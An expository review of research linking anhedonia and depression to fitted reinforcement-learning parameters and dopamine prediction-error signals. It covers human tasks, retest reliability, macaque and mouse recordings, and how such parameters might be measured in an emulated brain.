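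Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, tested 155 people aged 16 to 25, most of whom had few or moderate symptoms of depression. The rewards were photographs of puppies, with photographs of adult dogs as the lesser reward. In one block of 25 trials, participants learned which of two shapes more often led to a puppy. In another, they learned which shape more often required 35 key presses instead of 60.

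More anhedonic participants chose more randomly in both blocks, with correlations of about 0.16, while learning rates had no significant relation to anhedonia. But the reward result came from one anhedonia questionnaire and the effort result from another, and neither survived correction for multiple comparisons, which the paper's abstract does not mention. Participants who anticipated less pleasure in daily life also gave the puppy pictures lower ratings for wanting and liking. These correlations were stronger, at about 0.31, and survived correction.

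*Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct negative result. The researchers screened 1,000 people online and selected 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with very little. Over 200 trials, participants chose among three options, each with changing chances of winning and losing tokens. The model fitted to their choices had separate learning rates and sensitivities for rewards and punishments, and none of these four parameters differed reliably between the groups. Average reward sensitivity was slightly higher in the anhedonic group (5.89 versus 5.53), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For each parameter, the data were 3.4 to 6 times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed.

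This result counts against a large effect of anhedonia, but not a small one. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, and the differences reported by Cheng and colleagues and by Pike and Robinson are smaller than that. Detecting a difference of 0.2 as reliably would take about 400 people in each group. Ramaswamy and colleagues also did not ask participants about psychiatric history or medication, so the result may not apply to patients.

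The choice of task may matter too. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues, in which depressed people differed from healthy people by 0.64 standard deviations in reward bias, which the cartoon-mouth game measures. They differed by only 0.35 in reinforcement learning. Bari and colleagues' account might explain the gap. If anhedonic people mainly lack the habit of favouring one key when unsure what they saw, they should have the most difficulty in a game where they have to guess.

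### Slow learning instead of weak reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found nearly the reverse of Huys and colleagues' result. They had 69 depressed and 32 healthy people choose between two abstract symbols, one of which gave the better outcome 75% of the time. The better outcome was a larger win in some blocks and a smaller loss in others.

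Among the depressed participants, those with more severe anhedonia had lower learning rates for rewards and higher sensitivity to outcomes. These associations were 2.6 and 2.0 standard errors from zero, respectively. Neither appeared when the analysis included the healthy participants.

The two studies measure slightly different sensitivities. In the cartoon-mouth game, ρ is the value of a small sum of money compared with nothing. Every outcome in Brown and colleagues' reward blocks was a win, so their parameter reflects how much more a large win counts than a small one. A person could care little about either size of win and still distinguish sharply between the two.

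The fitting procedure might also contribute to the reversal. A fit that underestimates the learning rate tends to overestimate sensitivity, which could produce the combination that Brown and colleagues observed. They report that they could estimate the parameters independently with their task, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Children at risk of depression may also learn more slowly from rewards. Sullivan‐Toole, Haynes and colleagues (2025), in *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development*, followed 208 children who were 9 to 14 years old at the start, 74 of whom had mothers with a history of depression. The children played a card game up to five times over three years, deciding on each trial whether to play or pass. At about age 11, those with a family history had a reward learning rate roughly a tenth lower than the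 others (p = 0.041). The children's own symptoms of anxiety and depression did not improve the prediction of learning rate.

In the same study, reward learning rates fell as the children grew older, even though their play improved. Some decks in the game offered tempting wins but lost money overall, so adjusting less after each win could be an advantage. An experimenter who found a low learning rate in an emulation would therefore have to ask what rate suited the task before calling it a defect.

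### Changes after therapy and training

If a parameter tracks anhedonia, it should change as the symptoms change. Brown and colleagues retested 28 of their depressed participants after 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. Participants whose symptoms improved more had a larger rise in their learning rate for rewards, though the 90% interval for this association only just excluded zero. Changes in outcome sensitivity were not reliably related to improvement. Because symptoms tend to improve together during therapy, the researchers analysed total symptoms, so the result is not specific to anhedonia. They also had no comparison group of depressed people who did not receive therapy.

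A different parameter changed in the pilot study *Components of Behavioral Activation Therapy for Depression Engage Specific Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms*, in which 13 outpatients began nine weeks of behavioural activation. During the weeks devoted to pursuing rewards, treatment had more effect on patients whose Pavlovian bias toward reward increased. Robinson and Chase describe this bias as one toward actions that lead to reward, separate from what a person has learned about each option. Only 12 patients finished the trial, so the result is at most a reason to run a larger trial.

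Harlé, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals*, tried to change a parameter directly. They randomly assigned 50 anhedonic people with symptoms of depression or anxiety to one of two versions of a slot-machine game. In both versions, the machines paid out on about two-thirds of plays. Some machines in the active version were much better than others, so it was worth finding the best one, whereas those in the sham version were nearly alike. Everyone played a separate three-machine game before and after the training.

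The inverse temperature rose by 1.13 in the active group and by 0.23 in the sham group (p = 0.033), a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The model's other parameters did not change significantly. Harlé and colleagues treat a higher inverse temperature as greater reward sensitivity. A simpler explanation is that people who had just practised finding and sticking with a good machine kept doing so in a very similar game. The trial had no healthy comparison group, so it can't show whether the participants' inverse temperature was low to begin with.

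Positive mood rose by about 1.2 points in the active group and fell by about 1.6 in the sham group, from a starting average near 20. Neither group's change was clearly different from zero, although the difference between the groups was just significant. An exploratory analysis linked better mood to choosing the machine that seemed most rewarding more often during training. But people who play well also win more, and winning may have improved their mood.

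The experiment used only one training session. If so little practice can raise the inverse temperature, its value in an emulation will depend partly on which tasks the emulation has recently performed. A low value might mean only that the emulation has had no reason to choose carefully.

### Stress in people and rodents

Stress often precedes depression, so researchers use it to study how the disorder might begin. In the shock-threat experiment that Huys and colleagues reanalysed, stress seemed to affect ρ and the learning rate about equally. That experiment used a harder version of the cartoon-mouth game and supplied 58 of the 63 sessions in which the model predicted choices no better than chance. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, stressed people were more likely to drop an option after a bad result, while good results influenced them about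 as much as before. They also held on to old values longer, which amounts to a lower learning rate.

Brief threats in a laboratory are a poor substitute for months of hardship. Researchers can stress animals for weeks and test them before and after, but they have rarely fitted learning models to the animals' choices. Most have relied on sucrose tests instead. According to the review of methods in *Social defeat-induced anhedonia*, stress has increased sucrose drinking in some experiments, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. The results vary with the animals' species, strain and sex, the kind of stress, the food available and the strength of the solution. The clearest changes usually appear during or just after chronic stress and soon fade.

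*Trauma Disrupts Reinforcement Learning in Rats* (Bielawski, Drapała and colleagues, 2022) used a task closer to the ones people perform. Twenty rats chose between two pictures on a touchscreen. One picture produced a drop of protein shake 90% of the time and the other 10%. After the rats had learned the first pair, the researchers gave them a new pair. For ten of the rats, they also placed a sponge soaked in bobcat urine in the test chamber, day after day. These rats learned the new pair less well than they had learned the first, and less well than the ten rats that had a clean sponge.

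The researchers considered fitting a learning model but had too little data, because each rat completed at most 20 trials a day. Their result therefore can't show whether the rats learned more slowly, cared less about the shake, or chose more randomly. The smell was also present while the rats were learning, so they may have been too frightened to attend to the pictures. The rats still worked for the shake voluntarily, and Bielawski and colleagues conclude that the stress impaired reward learning without causing full anhedonia.

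Longer experiments would help, and some of the equipment already exists. Verharen and colleagues' model of the sucrose test needs only a record of which bottle a mouse licks and when. A laboratory that logs individual licks could fit it to data from the same mice before and after several weeks of stress, and test whether stress lowers the value of sucrose to the mice or only makes them slower to find it.

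## How accurately behaviour reveals the parameters

A fitted learning rate can be wrong because of estimation error, since choices are noisy and an experiment records only a limited number of them. Even a perfect fit can mislead if the same subject learns quickly in one task and slowly in another. The fitted value then describes how the subject learned in one task on one occasion, rather than a stable property of the subject.

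An emulation could remove most estimation error. An experimenter could restore it to the same saved state and run the same task a thousand times, with different random outcomes each time, until the random errors in the fits averaged out. Reading the parameters from the emulation's internal state might not require observing choices at all. But if a different task, started from the same saved state, gave a different learning rate, the subject would have no single real learning rate for more runs or internal access to reveal.

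Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, tested four assumptions behind the use of fitted parameters in psychiatry:

1. Fitting a model to simulated choices recovers the parameters that produced them.
2. A person's parameters stay similar over time.
3. Parameters with similar meanings agree across tasks.
4. Parameters are related to symptoms.

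The researchers recruited 548 people online. They completed seven mental health questionnaires and five tasks, and 115 of them did the tasks again two weeks later. In the four-armed bandit task, players chose among four doors whose chances of gain and loss changed gradually. In the effort task, they decided whether a few points were worth a round of sorting digits into odd and even. In the exploration task, they chose between two slot machines at a time, and in the gambling task, between a sure amount and a coin flip. The reward bias task was a version of the cartoon-mouth game with moving dots instead of faces.

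### Recovering known parameters

Pike and colleagues simulated choices from each person's fitted parameters, fitted the model again to those choices, and correlated the new values with the original ones. Most correlations were above 0.75, which they class as excellent. The lowest, about 0.46, was for reward sensitivity in the reward bias task, the parameter most relevant to anhedonia. So even for simulated players who follow the model exactly, the fitted value accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the true one.

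This is estimation error, and more trials should reduce it. The task had only 100 trials, and only 40 could earn a reward. If the error variance shrinks in proportion to the number of trials, 1,000 trials would raise the correlation from 0.46 to about 0.85. A person might get bored or change strategy over so many trials, but an experimenter could give an emulation ten runs of 100 trials, each starting from the same saved state.

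The poor recovery may not apply to the original cartoon-mouth game, for which Huys and colleagues had 300 trials per session. Players of the original game also had to learn which machine paid more often, whereas Pike and colleagues told their players. The best-fitting model still contained a learning rate, which is hard to estimate when players have little to learn.

More trials don't help when two parameters can compensate for each other exactly. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by repeating their recovery tests on simulated data without noise. Their 67 healthy volunteers rated and chose among everyday rewards, punishments and efforts, such as getting a chocolate cookie or climbing five flights of stairs. Most also squeezed a handgrip for imaginary payments of one cent to 20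 euros.

In the handgrip task, a fatigue parameter had a recovery correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with realistic noise and 0.97 without it, so noise was the main problem. In the rating and choice tasks, the researchers also estimated how much a person's values varied from item to item. Recovery was about 0.44 with noise and still modest without it, which they attribute to the model. In that model, values trade off against the slopes of the choice and rating rules, just as ρ does against β, and one of the slopes had a recovery correlation of only 0.04. Internal access might help separate these parameters, which extra trials can't do.

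### Testing the same people again

Retest reliability measures how well a score preserves the differences between people from one session to the next, where 1 is perfect. When Pike and colleagues fitted the two sessions separately, reliability averaged 0.43. A joint model of both sessions, which allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, raised the average to 0.64. The difference gives a rough idea of how much estimation error had lowered the first average.

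The reward bias task again did worst. Three of its four parameters had a retest reliability of zero by either method, so a person's score in one session did not predict their score in the other. Noisy data may not be the only cause, because a different model of the same task gave slightly more stable parameters.

Other studies have found middling reliability too. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, retested 50 healthy people on a four-armed bandit after two weeks and found good reliability for the learning rates but only fair reliability for the sensitivities to reward and punishment. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility*, a study that included people with psychotic disorders, the reliability of fitted parameters ranged from 0.30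 to 0.61, no better than that of simple measures of behaviour.

A low reliability score could mean that the fit was noisy or that the person had changed. Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, had 384 people play a learning game on their own devices up to 31 times, with 150 choices per run. Learning rates and reward sensitivity had reliabilities of only 0.22 to 0.53. But the researchers fitted each run separately, so these figures combine noise with real change in the players.

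In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), Schurr, Reznik and colleagues tested whether fitted parameters vary because of estimation error or because people's behaviour changes. They gave 90 people seven tasks every week for 12 weeks, and the reliability of the parameters ranged from about 0.5 to 0.99. They then simulated people whose parameters never changed and fitted those data in the same way. Reliability was nearly perfect for every parameter, so the fitted values of real people varied because their behaviour changed from week to week, not because there were too few trials. However, the simulation assumes that people follow the model. If they sometimes switch to a strategy that the model lacks, the fitted values will change even if the quantity they are meant to measure stays the same.

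Some of this variation could be useful. In one of the tasks, people responded less randomly when they reported a better mood. Pike and colleagues point out that a parameter meant to reflect daily mood should change as mood changes. A reward sensitivity that fell whenever an emulation felt low and recovered afterward would be a good sign of mood despite its poor retest reliability.

Practice can also change a parameter, and this is harder to interpret. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025), 103 people watched robots pass through a scanner. They could press a key to repair a robot or leave it alone, and they learned which to do from the points they won or lost. From the first session to one three days later, their fitted sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled, while their learning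 rate for rewards fell.

Points probably did not become three times as valuable to people in three days. The model has no separate inverse temperature, so its sensitivity parameter also reflects how consistently people choose. Zorowitz and colleagues think many players had noticed that every robot that needed a key press had a matching one that did not, which let them work out some of the answers by elimination. The learning model did not include this strategy, and its parameters changed to fit the new behaviour. More trials would have made the tripled estimate more precise, but not a better measure of how much people cared about points.

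Players ranked nearly the same on sensitivity from one session to the next, with correlations of 0.90 for reward and 0.97 for punishment. The correlation for the reward learning rate was only 0.40. The researchers then designed a version with 24 robots instead of eight, arranged so that players could no longer use elimination, and tested 110 new people. The reliability of the reward learning rate rose to 0.85, and the other parameters they report ranged from 0.69 to 0.98. Sensitivity still rose somewhat with practice, so an experimenter comparing an emulation before and after stress would need to give it the same amount of practice before each test.

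### Comparing one task with another

If reward sensitivity and learning rate are properties of a person, they should agree across tasks. Pike and colleagues found little agreement. The best match was between the inverse temperatures of the bandit and exploration tasks, with a correlation of 0.23. Fitting both tasks in one model, to allow for noise, raised the correlation to 0.35, but the two parameters still share only about 12% of their variation. Grouping all the parameters by task had more statistical support than grouping similar parameters together, although neither grouping fitted well.

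Noise therefore explains part of the mismatch between inverse temperatures, but most of it seems to be real. The study provides much less evidence about learning rates, because only two tasks had a model with a learning rate, and one of them was the unreliable reward bias task.

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) provide a better test in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. Participants learned which flower each butterfly preferred, looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes that swapped roles without warning, and learned which button went with each of several pictures. The average learning rate after good outcomes was 0.22 for the butterflies, 0.77 for the boxes and 0.07 for the pictures. Starting from an expectation of zero, someone with a rate of 0.77 learns as much from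 one win as someone with a rate of 0.07 learns from about 20 wins in a row.

The best learning rate differed between the tasks. The boxes swapped often, so it helped players to rely on recent results. An empty box was also weak evidence of a wrong choice, because even the correct box was sometimes empty, whereas a wrong button in the picture task was always wrong. As a result, the learning rate after bad outcomes rose into early adulthood in the picture task, but in the box task it fell until about age 13 to 15 before rising again. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how learning changes with age.

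Estimation error does not explain the disagreement between tasks. Eckstein and colleagues simulated players with the same parameters in all three tasks, and their fitting method detected the agreement every time. In most comparisons, real people's parameters agreed less across tasks than those of the simulated players. People who learned quickly from good outcomes with the butterflies tended to do so in each of the other tasks, but their rates of learning from good outcomes with the boxes and with the pictures were unrelated. Choice noise was more consistent across tasks than learning rates were, but it also did not match between the boxes and the pictures.

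The models also contributed to the differences. The model for the picture task had a separate component for working memory, and that component's parameters helped to predict people's learning rates in the butterfly task. Those learning rates therefore partly reflected what the picture task's model treated as memory. Later sections discuss why the brain might produce this overlap.

Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". People might still have a stable tendency to learn faster when conditions change often. But a model with a fixed learning rate does not represent that tendency, so an experimenter would need a different model to look for it in an emulation.

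Reward sensitivity has a similar problem. Jaffré and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between how much people valued the everyday rewards and how strongly money affected their grip. The two measures had retest reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.55 over four weeks, so if both measured the same quantity, the expected correlation would be about √(0.69 × 0.55), or 0.62. The two tasks' measures of sensitivity to effort were also unrelated. Only 58 people did both tasks, which is enough to rule out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

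Each measure was fairly stable, so the problem is that two different quantities share a name. One is how attractive a person expects a cookie or a child's smile to be, and the other is how much harder they squeeze for an extra euro. Measuring either one exactly in an emulation would not reveal the other.

### Weak links with symptoms

Before the study, Pike and colleagues predicted several links between parameters and symptoms, and two received partial support. People with more anxiety and low mood had lower reward sensitivity in the effort task (r = −0.098), and people with less motivation and interest had lower reward sensitivity in the reward bias task (r = −0.101). Each correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation in symptoms. Neither was significant when the researchers used a standard questionnaire for depression or anticipated pleasure instead of a score that combined several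 questionnaires. In the abstract, they name the bandit task instead of the reward bias task as the second task related to symptoms. However, they had predicted faster learning from punishment in depression for the bandit task, and that result narrowly missed significance. In a wider search of all the parameters and symptoms, no link survived correction for multiple comparisons.

Removing estimation error would probably not make these links strong. If noise alone explains why the average retest reliability is only 0.43, an error-free parameter would raise a correlation of 0.10 to 0.10/√0.43, or about 0.15, which still accounts for little more than 2% of the variation. When the researchers allowed for noise directly, the size of the link rose only to 0.11 in the effort task. In the reward bias task it fell to 0.02, but that estimate was so uncertain that a strong link could have gone undetected.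 A better measurement could still change the result for that task.

The participants were also members of the public, most without severe symptoms, so the relationship might be stronger among patients. But the differences between patients and healthy people in earlier studies were small too.

The questionnaires also add error. They cover weeks or a lifetime, while a task lasts half an hour at most. Jaffré and colleagues found no reliable link between either measure of reward and scores on the Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale. But the scale's retest correlation over a month was only 0.10 in their healthy volunteers, perhaps because few of them had much anhedonia to report. Even an exact measure of reward sensitivity could not predict such an unstable score.

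## Reward sensitivity and prediction-error gain in dopamine circuits

Choices give only a rough estimate of reward sensitivity, and they can't separate prediction-error gain from learning rate. Brain recordings might do better with both, because the firing of certain dopamine neurons roughly tracks the prediction error in a learning model. Most of these neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Many of their fibres run to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where dopamine changes the strength of synapses.

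### How dopamine neurons respond to reward

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published the classic recordings of dopamine neurons in macaques in 1997. The neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a picture predicted the juice, they responded to the picture and no longer to the juice. If the predicted juice failed to arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* explains that this pattern matches a prediction error, which is positive for a surprise reward, zero for an expected one and negative for a missing one.

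Temporal difference learning extends the basic model to explain the burst at the picture. It computes an error at every moment by adding any change in expected future reward to the reward received. The picture appeared without warning, so it raised the monkey's expected future reward and produced a positive error.

To measure a parameter, an experimenter needs the size of these responses as well as their direction. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, recorded from monkeys that earned a drink by moving their eyes to a target at the right time. This time was hidden and changed about every 100 trials, so the drinks varied in size. For 50 neurons, the researchers calculated how firing after each outcome depended on the current reward and on each of the previous ten.

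The learning model predicts a particular pattern. If the expectation Q comes from past rewards, and the neuron adds g spikes per second for each unit of error, then

firing = baseline + gρ × [r(now) − α r(1 back) − α(1 − α) r(2 back) − …].

The current reward should have a positive weight, and earlier rewards should have negative weights that shrink with age. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights would be in the ratio 1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. Bayer and Glimcher found this kind of pattern, and rewards up to six or seven trials back affected the firing. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons.

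The match failed for bad surprises because these neurons fire only about five times a second at rest, so their rate has little room to fall. When the outcome was much worse than expected they stopped firing, so the rate was the same for a bad surprise and a terrible one. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, another review, recommends accounting for the full length of the pause in firing. An experimenter who measured only the firing rate would underestimate the gain for bad surprises, and a difference between the gains for good and bad surprises changes what a subject learns to expect.

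The size of the dopamine response also did not predict how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial. The monkeys were highly trained and seemed to rely on some other strategy, while their dopamine neurons continued to compute prediction errors. A parameter read from dopamine neurons could therefore differ from one fitted to choices even if both measurements were accurate.

### How the brain subtracts expectation

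In *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015) tested whether dopamine neurons subtract expected reward from actual reward. They gave mice drops of water from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, either without warning or after an odour that signalled when the water would come but not how much. The odour reduced the response by about the same number of spikes for every drop size, a little over three per second, as expected if the neurons subtract. Division would have removed more spikes from large responses than from small ones. Subtraction described the responses of 35 of 40 individual neurons.

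The researchers also found that part of the expectation comes from nearby neurons that release GABA, a chemical that inhibits other cells. These neurons fire while the animal waits for a reward. When the researchers used light to make them fire about ten extra spikes per second, dopamine neurons responded less to reward, as if the mouse had expected it. Suppressing the GABA neurons partly restored the response to expected rewards. In another group of mice, the researchers stimulated the GABA neurons whenever one odour appeared. Those mice came to lick less for that odour than for another that brought the same reward, even on test trials without stimulation.

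*Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that normal prediction-error signals in rats require the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. A fault in the hippocampus could therefore distort the prediction error even if the dopamine neurons and the response to reward were healthy.

*Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error* (Eshel, Tian and colleagues, 2016), from the same laboratory, compared individual neurons. The largest reward added only 2 spikes per second in some cells and almost 30 in others, but the curves relating response to reward size had the same shape. One scaling factor per neuron explained, on average, 84% of the variation in its responses. An experimenter can therefore learn little about an animal from a single neuron's slope, and would have to average over many cells or follow the same cells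 from before the stress to after it.

The curves also flatten as rewards get larger, so a slope measured with large drops will be lower than one measured with small drops. Slopes can be compared only if they were measured with the same drop sizes.

### Value to the animal or amount of juice

Dopamine responses can reveal ρ only if they depend on what a reward is worth to the animal. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys for several years to bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. Bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with them. This link between dopamine and subjective value is probably the best evidence that reward sensitivity has a physical counterpart.

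*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* supports the same conclusion with gambles. In each gamble, a monkey had an equal chance of getting a smaller or a larger drink of juice. The two drinks always differed by 0.3 millilitres, but some gambles used small drinks and others used large ones. The dopamine responses tracked how much the monkey valued the extra juice, rather than its volume.

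A reward's value also depends on what the animal has just done. *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal* (Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami, 2019) reports that monkeys had larger dopamine responses to reward, and learned faster, after a more demanding action. An emulated mouse that had to climb for its sugar might therefore appear to have a higher ρ than one that only had to turn its head.

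Some of the dopamine response may be unrelated to value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when the flavour of an expected reward changed, as well as when extra drops arrived (*Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, 2024). If an experimenter switched an emulated mouse from one sweet drink to another, part of the burst could reflect the change of taste.

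### Telling weak reward from a weak signal

The equation for firing contains ρ and g only as a product. Halving either one halves every weight, so the slope of firing against reward can't be used to distinguish them once the animal has adjusted its expectations. Their effects differ before it adjusts. Suppose a healthy neuron adds four spikes per second for each unit of prediction error, and a drop of sugar is worth one unit to a healthy mouse. The table shows the change in firing from baseline.

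| State of the mouse | Unexpected sugar | Fully expected sugar | Expected sugar missing | Learned expectation (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (ρ = 1, g = 4) | +4 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Low ρ (0.5), before relearning | +2 | −2 | −4 | 1 |
| Low ρ (0.5), after relearning | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Low gain (g = 2) | +2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

An experimenter could use the second row by teaching a mouse that a tone means sugar, then stressing the mouse and not playing the tone again until the stress was over. If ρ had fallen, the mouse would hear the tone and expect as much reward as before, the sugar would fall short, and dopamine firing would dip. If only the gain had fallen, the sugar would match the expectation and firing would not change.

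This test needs no emulation, but it assumes that the mouse stores a fixed value for the tone. If the mouse instead recalculated the value of sugar from its current needs, it would lower its expectation at once and the dip would not appear.

Another option is to measure the expectation separately. After relearning, low ρ lowers Q but low gain does not, so the GABA neurons that carry part of the expectation should fire less only if ρ is low. The experimenter could also bypass the reward by making the GABA neurons fire ten extra spikes per second, as Eshel and colleagues did, and counting how many spikes the dopamine neurons lose. They should lose fewer than before the stress if gain is low, but the usual number if ρ is low, because the artificial signal doesn't depend on the value of sugar.

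The fault may also lie downstream of the dopamine neuron's firing. The neuron might release less dopamine per spike, or the receiving cells might have less sensitive receptors. The neuron's initial response to sugar would be normal, but each surprise would change the synapses less. Later bursts can then be larger than in a healthy mouse, because the expectation of sugar rises more slowly. After ten drops of sugar, a healthy mouse with a learning rate of 0.2 has an expectation of 0.89, and the next drop adds only about 0.4 spikes per second. If each burst has a quarter of its normal effect on synapses, the expectation reaches only 0.40, and the next drop adds 2.4 spikes per second. An experimenter who recorded only spikes might mistake this impairment for greater enjoyment of sugar.

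An animal without anhedonia can also show a small dopamine response to a reward if it expected the reward. In Eshel and colleagues' comparison of individual neurons, the response to water was about 80% lower when an odour predicted the water with 90% probability than when the water was a complete surprise. An emulated mouse that received sugar all day would show small bursts because it had learned to expect sugar. An experimenter therefore can't interpret a response without knowing what the animal expected.

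### Error signals in depressed people

Researchers can't usually record from single dopamine neurons in depressed people, so they rely on functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of many thousands of cells. They use a learning model to calculate the prediction error on each trial, then test how strongly the signal in a brain region rises and falls with it.

Kumar, Goer and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired reward prediction error encoding and striatal-midbrain connectivity in depression*, scanned 25 unmedicated people with major depression and 26 healthy people while they learned to choose between pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won $10 on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. In another pair, the symbols brought losses with the same probabilities. The depressed group learned less well from wins, choosing the better symbol about 80% of the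 time, against 88% in the healthy group, but avoided losses as well as the healthy group did.

The reward prediction-error signal in the right striatum was weaker in the depressed group by 0.77 standard deviations (p = 0.008). The left striatum showed no difference, and a whole-brain search found no group differences. The result therefore depends on the researchers having chosen a few regions in advance. They had good reasons to choose the striatum, but not to expect a difference on only one side.

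Kumar and colleagues also used the same learning rate for everyone, 0.3 for rewards. If depressed people actually learned more slowly, the model would miscalculate their prediction errors and could make their signal look weaker than it is. The effect would probably be small. For someone who keeps choosing the same symbol and has a true learning rate of 0.1, it would lower the measured slope by about 8% once learning had settled. The researchers also ran checks for this problem.

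Even if the difference is real, either low reward sensitivity or low gain could have caused it, because the model gave a $10 win the same value for everyone and the slope therefore reflects gρ. The groups did not differ detectably in the ventral tegmental area, where many of the dopamine neurons lie, and the connection between that area and the right striatum seemed weaker in depression. These findings favour a fault after the error is computed. But the area is small and hard to image, and it contains other kinds of neurons, which MRI can't distinguish from dopamine cells.

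The evidence for a link with anhedonia is weaker still. Within the depressed group, the error signal did not correlate significantly with scores on the Snaith-Hamilton scale. The signal was weaker in people with worse depression overall (r = −0.43) and in those who had had more episodes (r = −0.59, in only 18 people), but neither result survived correction for the ten correlations tested. With 25 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to reach significance even without that correction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with anhedonia.

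*Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* (Mahmud and Efremov, 2026) reviews other imaging studies that found weaker error signals in people with more severe anhedonia. Its abstract describes the signal as scaling directly with anhedonia, which is too strong given the results of Kumar and colleagues. In 2017, Rutledge and colleagues also found normal striatal error signals in depressed people, using a task that involved no learning.

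More studies have measured the brain's response to winning without fitting a learning model. *Reward Processing in Depression* pooled 38 functional MRI studies and 12 studies using EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. In 14 studies that searched the whole brain for responses to reward feedback, depressed people and those at risk tended to have weaker responses in the caudate, part of the striatum. Thirteen of the 14 reported a decrease. The method checks whether studies report differences in the same place, so it doesn't show how large those differences are.

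In the EEG studies, the difference between the responses to losses and gains was 0.38 standard deviations smaller in depression. The effect was 0.50 in studies of people under 18 and a nonsignificant 0.26 in studies of adults, but the two age groups did not differ reliably.

These results make a weaker response to reward in depression fairly credible, but they measure prediction-error gain poorly. Only four of the MRI studies used a reward-learning task. In the others, a weak response to a win could mean that the money was worth less to the person, that they had been more confident of winning, or that the prediction-error signal itself was weak.

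Reward responses can be weak outside a depressive episode, which makes it hard to infer current mood from them. In the studies that followed adolescents over time, weaker reward responses came before the onset of depression. Mahmud and Efremov also cite evidence that reduced responsiveness to reward persists after recovery. A weak response in an emulation might therefore show that it was prone to depression, even if its current mood was good.

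Drug experiments provide more direct evidence that dopamine affects mood. According to Mahmud and Efremov, a drug that blocks dopamine production can bring on or worsen depressive symptoms in people who are depressed or have recovered from depression. This suggests that losing dopamine can contribute to the illness in vulnerable people. But the drug lowers background dopamine as well as the bursts, and it also reduces noradrenaline, so the symptoms can't be attributed specifically to a change in prediction-error gain.

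### Dopamine neurons in stressed rodents

Recordings from rodents could settle some of these questions, but the results depend on the kind of stress. In chronic social defeat, researchers repeatedly expose a mouse to a larger, aggressive one. Some mice, called susceptible, then avoid other mice, while others seem resilient. Mahmud and Efremov report that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area fire faster and in more bursts in the susceptible mice. Chronic mild stress, which involves weeks of wet bedding, tilted cages and disrupted light, tends instead to reduce the number of active dopamine neurons. One study found a drop of about 50% in males and 75% in females.

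The extra firing after social defeat occurs mainly in dopamine neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum closely involved in motivation. In the same mice, neurons that project to the prefrontal cortex mostly fire less. A single "dopamine gain" averaged over the whole brain could therefore show no change even if gain rose in one pathway and fell in another.

Mahmud and Efremov suggest that defeat demands constant vigilance, while prolonged, uncontrollable stress gradually reduces motivation. This would explain the difference, but the two procedures differ in so many ways that it remains a guess. Either way, fast and slow firing can both accompany depression-like behaviour, so the overall rate is a poor indicator of mood.

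Most of these experiments measured spontaneous firing, not prediction-error gain. A neuron could fire twice as fast at rest and still add the same number of spikes for an unexpected reward. The number of active cells is more relevant, because the striatum receives dopamine from the whole population. If half the neurons fall silent and the rest respond normally, an unexpected reward releases roughly half as much dopamine. Averaging the gain over only the active cells would miss this loss, so a reading from an emulation would have to include the silent ones.

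Dopamine's effect also depends on how quickly it is cleared after release. Depressed people with prominent anhedonia have less of the transporter that clears dopamine, which Mahmud and Efremov interpret as compensation for low dopamine. With fewer transporters, the dopamine from each release would last longer and could have more effect on the receiving cells. The most informative gain to measure in an emulation would therefore be the change in synaptic strength per unit of prediction error, since it includes all the earlier steps.

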